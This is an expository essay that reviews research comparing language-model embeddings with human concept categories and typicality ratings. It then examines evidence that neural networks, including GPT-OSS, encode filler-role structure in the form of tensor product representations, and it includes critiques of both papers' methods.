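*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors of more than 40 models with categories from three classic psychology experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). Participants in the experiments rated how good an example of its category each item was, such as a chair as an example of furniture. The paper reports 1,049 items in 34 categories for the combined list, although its category counts for the separate experiments (8, 10 and 18) add up to 36.

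The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. For each item, Shani and colleagues took the input embedding, plus the vector in every later layer when the item appeared in a sentence such as "This is a robin." They used k-means to group the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. Because k-means returns clusters for any data, it matters that they compared the clusters with the human categories. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

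All the models did better than chance. Average agreement was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The 0.45 figure is doubtful, because the detailed results table for the input embeddings has no score above 0.29. That table also lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so its columns may be mislabelled.

Model size mattered little in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of a token. Most of the other models are decoders, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. Encoders also did better in a smaller comparison between model families with matched training data. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words near it, scored about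 as well as the modern models. Simple statistics of word use therefore seem to be enough for broad noun categories, just as shared properties were enough for the linear network to separate animals from plants. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, however, larger models agreed better with the human categories, perhaps because smaller models had seen too little text in those languages.

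Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 saved copies from its training, which covered about 2.5 trillion tokens. Agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved slowly after that. During the slow phase, the layer with the best agreement moved from about layer 29 to layer 23. They interpret this as the model finding more efficient representations, and report that measures of sparsity and dimension also changed quickly at first and slowly later. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't test it. The analysis covers only one model and doesn't compare broad categories with narrow ones, so it can't show whether language models also learn broad distinctions first.

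### Typicality

People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange to be a more typical fruit than a squash. A vector could preserve these differences in typicality, which a category label discards. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, then correlated it with human typicality ratings. The table shows rank correlations for the largest dataset, Rosch's 1975 list of 552 items.

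| Model | Input embeddings | Layer with the best categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | same vectors |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| T5 large | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Phi 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The correlations are weak, especially for decoders. Shani and colleagues suggest that decoders do worse because they learn to predict the next token, while encoders and the older methods learn to represent words. They also conclude that the layers that separate categories best systematically preserve typicality less well. On this dataset, the correlation is much lower in the best layer than in the input embeddings for BERT and CLIP, but it is higher for 13 of the 30 models with both figures, so the drop isn't a general rule.

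The measure also has problems. The main text describes comparing each item with the category's name, while the caption to the full results describes comparing it with the centre of its cluster. With the scales defined as in the caption, agreement with people would produce negative correlations, but the paper treats positive ones as agreement. More fundamentally, the cosine similarity between "robin" and "bird" depends on everything the two vectors contain, including grammar and style. Typicality could lie along one direction, as it did in the linear network, and have little effect on overall similarity. The weak correlations therefore show that typicality isn't the main influence on distances in these models, but the models could still contain the information.

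### The claim that models compress better than people

Shani and colleagues' main claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the mean vector of its category. The first term is the complexity, as in the analysis of colour names. For hard categories and equally frequent items, it equals the entropy of the category sizes. The second term is the average squared distance from the mean, and a lower total is better. With $\beta = 1$, the k-means clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters that Shani and colleagues tried. They conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people accept inefficiency to preserve richer meanings.

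The method almost guarantees this result. The second term measures spread in the model's own vectors, even for the human categories, and k-means minimises that spread, so no grouping into the same number of clusters can have less of it than the best k-means solution. The human categories could score better overall only if their sizes were less even, which would lower the first term. If Rosch's ten categories from 1975 are roughly equal in size, their first term is close to the maximum of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, and k-means can hardly do worse. Even an untrained network with random vectors would probably appear to compress better than people.

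Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 4 and a mouse at 5 on a line. K-means groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the mouse, while people group the robin with the penguin and the bat with the mouse, because they separate birds from mammals.

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | $L$ | Bits about laying eggs | Bits about flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, penguin and mouse | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
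| Robin and penguin, bat and mouse | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

K-means scores much better on $L$, and only its clusters are useful for predicting which animals fly. But only the human categories predict which animals lay eggs. The human categories would also score better on $L$ if we measured spread in a space where the penguin was near the robin and the bat near the mouse. The score depends on the space in which we measure distances, so we can't use it to decide which grouping is more useful.

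Shani and colleagues say they used spread within categories because they had no external target $Y$. The analysis of colour names had one, and by that standard human categories came close to the limit. A fairer comparison would measure how much each grouping reveals, at the same complexity, about something outside the model, such as people's knowledge of the items' properties. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats the training of language models as lossy compression, notes that researchers don't agree on how to assess compression in general.

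Setting $\beta = 1$ is also arbitrary, because squared distances have no natural unit. Doubling every vector in a model quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged, even though the relations between the words stay the same. Comparing $L$ between models is therefore meaningful only if their vectors are on a common scale.

Across 13 models, $L$ had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning ($r = -0.20$, $p = 0.51$). Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent inefficiency of human concepts serves flexible thinking. But the test involved no people, and with 13 models a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be significant. The result is just as compatible with $L$ measuring nothing important to models or people. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect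 of human abstraction. Their evidence that models and people broadly agree on noun categories is much stronger than their evidence that the two differ in strategy.

### Binding words to positions

Categories of nouns form a taxonomy, but a symbol system in Harnad's sense also needs to combine its symbols, so that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have different meanings. If a network represented each sentence by adding its word vectors, both sentences would have the same vector, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which item fills which role, such as the chaser or the chased.

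In 1987 Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "subject" or "second item". Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f\otimes r$ is a matrix containing the product of each entry of $f$ with each entry of $r$. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

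Take the phrases "boat house", a house for boats, and "house boat", a boat that is a house. Let boat be $(2,1)$ and house be $(1,3)$, and let the roles "first" and "second" be $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Then

$$\text{boat house} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\text{house boat} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

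Adding the word vectors would give $(3,4)$ for both phrases, but the matrices differ. The first word of "boat house" can be found by multiplying the phrase's matrix by the role vector $(1,1)$, which gives $(4,2)$, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, which gives $(2,1)$, the vector for boat. The same calculation with $(1,-1)$ gives house. This calculation works because the two role vectors are at right angles, but a linear procedure can recover the fillers exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

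A network stores vectors, not matrices, and its coordinates need not line up with those of the formula. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore allow a linear transformation $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

After the transformation, no single number has to correspond to a word or a position, but the relations between structures remain regular. For instance, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for the letters Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to sequences would violate this equation. McCoy and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary networks learn vectors of this form without being designed to.

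### Fitting the formula to a network

Their method, DISCOVER, works as follows:

1. Record the vector that the network produces for each of many inputs.
2. Choose a set of roles and write each input as a list of filler-role pairs.
3. Find the filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the recorded ones, in squared error.
4. For new inputs, replace the network's own vector with the formula's vector and let the rest of the network continue. Count how often the whole output is correct.

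McCoy and colleagues first applied this to small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They used four architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers, and trained ten copies for each task. The roles that worked best gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the substituted vectors produced the right output more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% of the time in the other.

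How well the formula worked depended heavily on the choice of roles. It failed on all three tasks when all letters shared one role, which made it ignore order. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours worked less well than the better scheme, even though it used 729 roles rather than 21, so the good fit doesn't come merely from having many adjustable numbers. Networks that copied lists were generally easier to approximate with positions counted from the left, and networks that reversed them with positions counted from the right.

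When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, the formula without order worked fairly well. Input order doesn't affect the answer to this task, so the networks didn't have to preserve it. As in the information bottleneck, the target largely determined which distinctions survived, but for most architectures, roles that included order still gave a better approximation. The best roles for the standard transformer reached only 87.1%, so either its structure was less regular or the researchers hadn't found the right roles.

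### Sentences in seven language models

A language model has a separate vector for each token rather than a single vector for the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop, the earliest point at which the model has seen the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven open models, from GPT-2-XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

They first checked that this vector contained the sentence. For each layer, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector alone. It always reconstructed short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly, and it usually got more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the complex sentences exactly right. They then fed vectors from the fitted formula to the same transformer. When the roles were suitable, it reconstructed the short sentences perfectly and the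 lists about as well as before.

For complex sentences, positions in the word order worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the added transformer had to produce a parse instead of the sentence itself. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly a sequence of words. However, this experiment can't show that the language model uses the sequence, because a separate network read it.

McCoy and colleagues dealt with this problem in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input tokens in all 25 layers, except for tokens in text that was the same in every problem, and let the model produce the answer itself. They also tested whether each token's vector represented only that token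 or the preceding ones too.

The best formula put every preceding token into each vector, with task-specific roles such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". With this formula, average accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, which was only 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. Roles based only on word order worked reasonably well, but less well than the task-specific ones, so GPT-OSS's vectors for these tasks contained more than word order.

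### Editing the structure

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, we should be able to change one pair without changing the others. In the earlier example, subtracting "boat" in the first role and adding a different word in that role would change only the first word. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the networks' real vectors, using the fitted formula only to calculate the difference. The edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks, and the edited full-stop vectors worked nearly as well as the unedited ones.

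In GPT-OSS they tried 31 kinds of edit, which produced the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. Here are some examples:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer becomes −34 | 97.8% |
| Call a different function in a program | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
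| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Moving a relative clause could also require a verb in the output to change from singular to plural, so reordering words was not enough. Further tests on two of the sentence tasks compared edits that followed the grammatical structure with edits that followed only the word order, and only the first kind usually worked.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own vectors. Changing which word occupied a position still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position became much less reliable. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly with its own token and to spread information about its place in the structure over many tokens.

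### Filler-role pairs missing from the fit

Successful edits show that a network represents a structure as a sum of vectors, one for each part, but not that each vector combines a reusable filler with a reusable role. The network could instead have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The edits would still work, because we could subtract one of these vectors and add another.

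The fitted formula can reproduce such a lookup table. For the word lists, each of the 300 nouns had a vector of 300 numbers, and each of the 12 roles had a vector of 100. The noun vectors can therefore be linearly independent of one another, and so can the role vectors. If they are, $W$ can map each of the 3,600 noun-role pairs to any chosen vector, so a good fit isn't enough to show binding.

To rule out this possibility, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. For instance, the data might include the letter C in other positions and other letters in third position, but never C in third position. If the network combines fillers and roles systematically, what the formula learns about C and about the third position should predict the missing pair. This would not work if each pair had an unrelated vector. In tests on artificial models whose structure they knew,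 the formula generalised to withheld pairs only when binding was systematic.

They compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve. Suppose a list contains three missing pairs and the formula handles the others perfectly. Only one of the six ways to arrange the three leftover letters in the three empty positions is correct, so guessing would succeed one time in six. For $n$ missing pairs the chance is $1/n!$.

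With several missing pairs, the formula did better than this in all the small networks except the transformers that interleaved lists. It also did better for the full stops in all seven language models, and in GPT-OSS for every task except arithmetic. These fits needed an extra penalty on the formula's parameters to generalise well. This is the best evidence that the networks reuse fillers and roles. The failure on arithmetic is harder to interpret because noise could hide systematic binding, but it means the excellent fit and successful edits there don't establish binding.

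### What the approximation leaves open

McCoy and colleagues place their results between two positions in a long debate about symbols and networks. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind don't need symbols if networks can do the same work without them. In 2010, James McClelland, a co-author of the linear theory of semantic development, and others described symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading". Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can reproduce symbolic behaviour only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour the intermediate view Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but match them only approximately.

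The edits are evidence against a strong form of eliminativism, since changing the proposed structure changes the answers as expected. But an eliminativist could point out that a short symbolic program can solve all of these tasks perfectly. Any network that succeeds at them has to preserve the distinctions the program depends on, so a symbolic description is likely to fit well. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that most natural language tasks are only partly systematic. Networks outperform all known symbolic algorithms on those tasks, and the formula has not been tested on them.

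An implementationalist has to explain why the match is imperfect. McCoy and colleagues point to the edits that fail and to a result for complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. The added transformer, trained only on the real vectors, reconstructed 71% of the sentences from those vectors but 96% from the formula's vectors. They conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the formula supplies a clean one.

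This is plausible, but the formula computes its vector from the exact words and positions, so it can restore information that the real vector has lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure what GPT-OSS has stored. The experiment also didn't vary network size or training time, so it doesn't show that networks approach exact symbols as either increases. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant.

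The part of a vector that the formula misses may also be useful. The approximation can give correct answers without matching the vector exactly, so it can leave out anything the tested task doesn't need, just as a nearly collapsed image classifier can keep details that its labels don't capture. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example of discrete and continuous information working together in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. Whether certain neurons were on or off predicted which tokens needed nonlinear processing about as well as the neurons' exact activity did (79.2% against 78.8%). But the on-off pattern explained less of the variation in the size of the adjustment needed, with an $R^2$ of 0.22 against 0.36.

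DISCOVER can't determine whether fillers and roles are discrete, because the experimenter supplies a finite list of both. Tensor products also work with fillers and roles that vary continuously, and transformers can represent continuous belief states linearly. The words are already discrete in the input, and for GPT-OSS the task-specific roles come from a parsing procedure that McCoy and colleagues wrote. They chose this approach to study how networks represent known features instead of searching for unknown ones. DISCOVER also can't distinguish the tensor product from several related schemes that are special cases of the same formula.

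The formula describes the vectors but not the process that creates or uses them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. The network's later computations respond to the structure, but we don't know whether they follow anything like the general rules that Harnad required.

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained to translate sentences into representations of their meaning often made mistakes when a familiar word appeared in a new role, such as when "hedgehog", seen only as a subject in training, appeared as an object. This seems to conflict with reusable fillers and roles, but McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the formula, not from the networks' own training. A network might arrange its vectors systematically for the combinations it has seen and still be unable to produce the right vector for a new one. McCoy and colleagues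 compare this to Word2Vec, in which the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". If the training text had never contained "queen", the same arithmetic would still give a position in the space, but nothing in Word2Vec's training would have put the word there.
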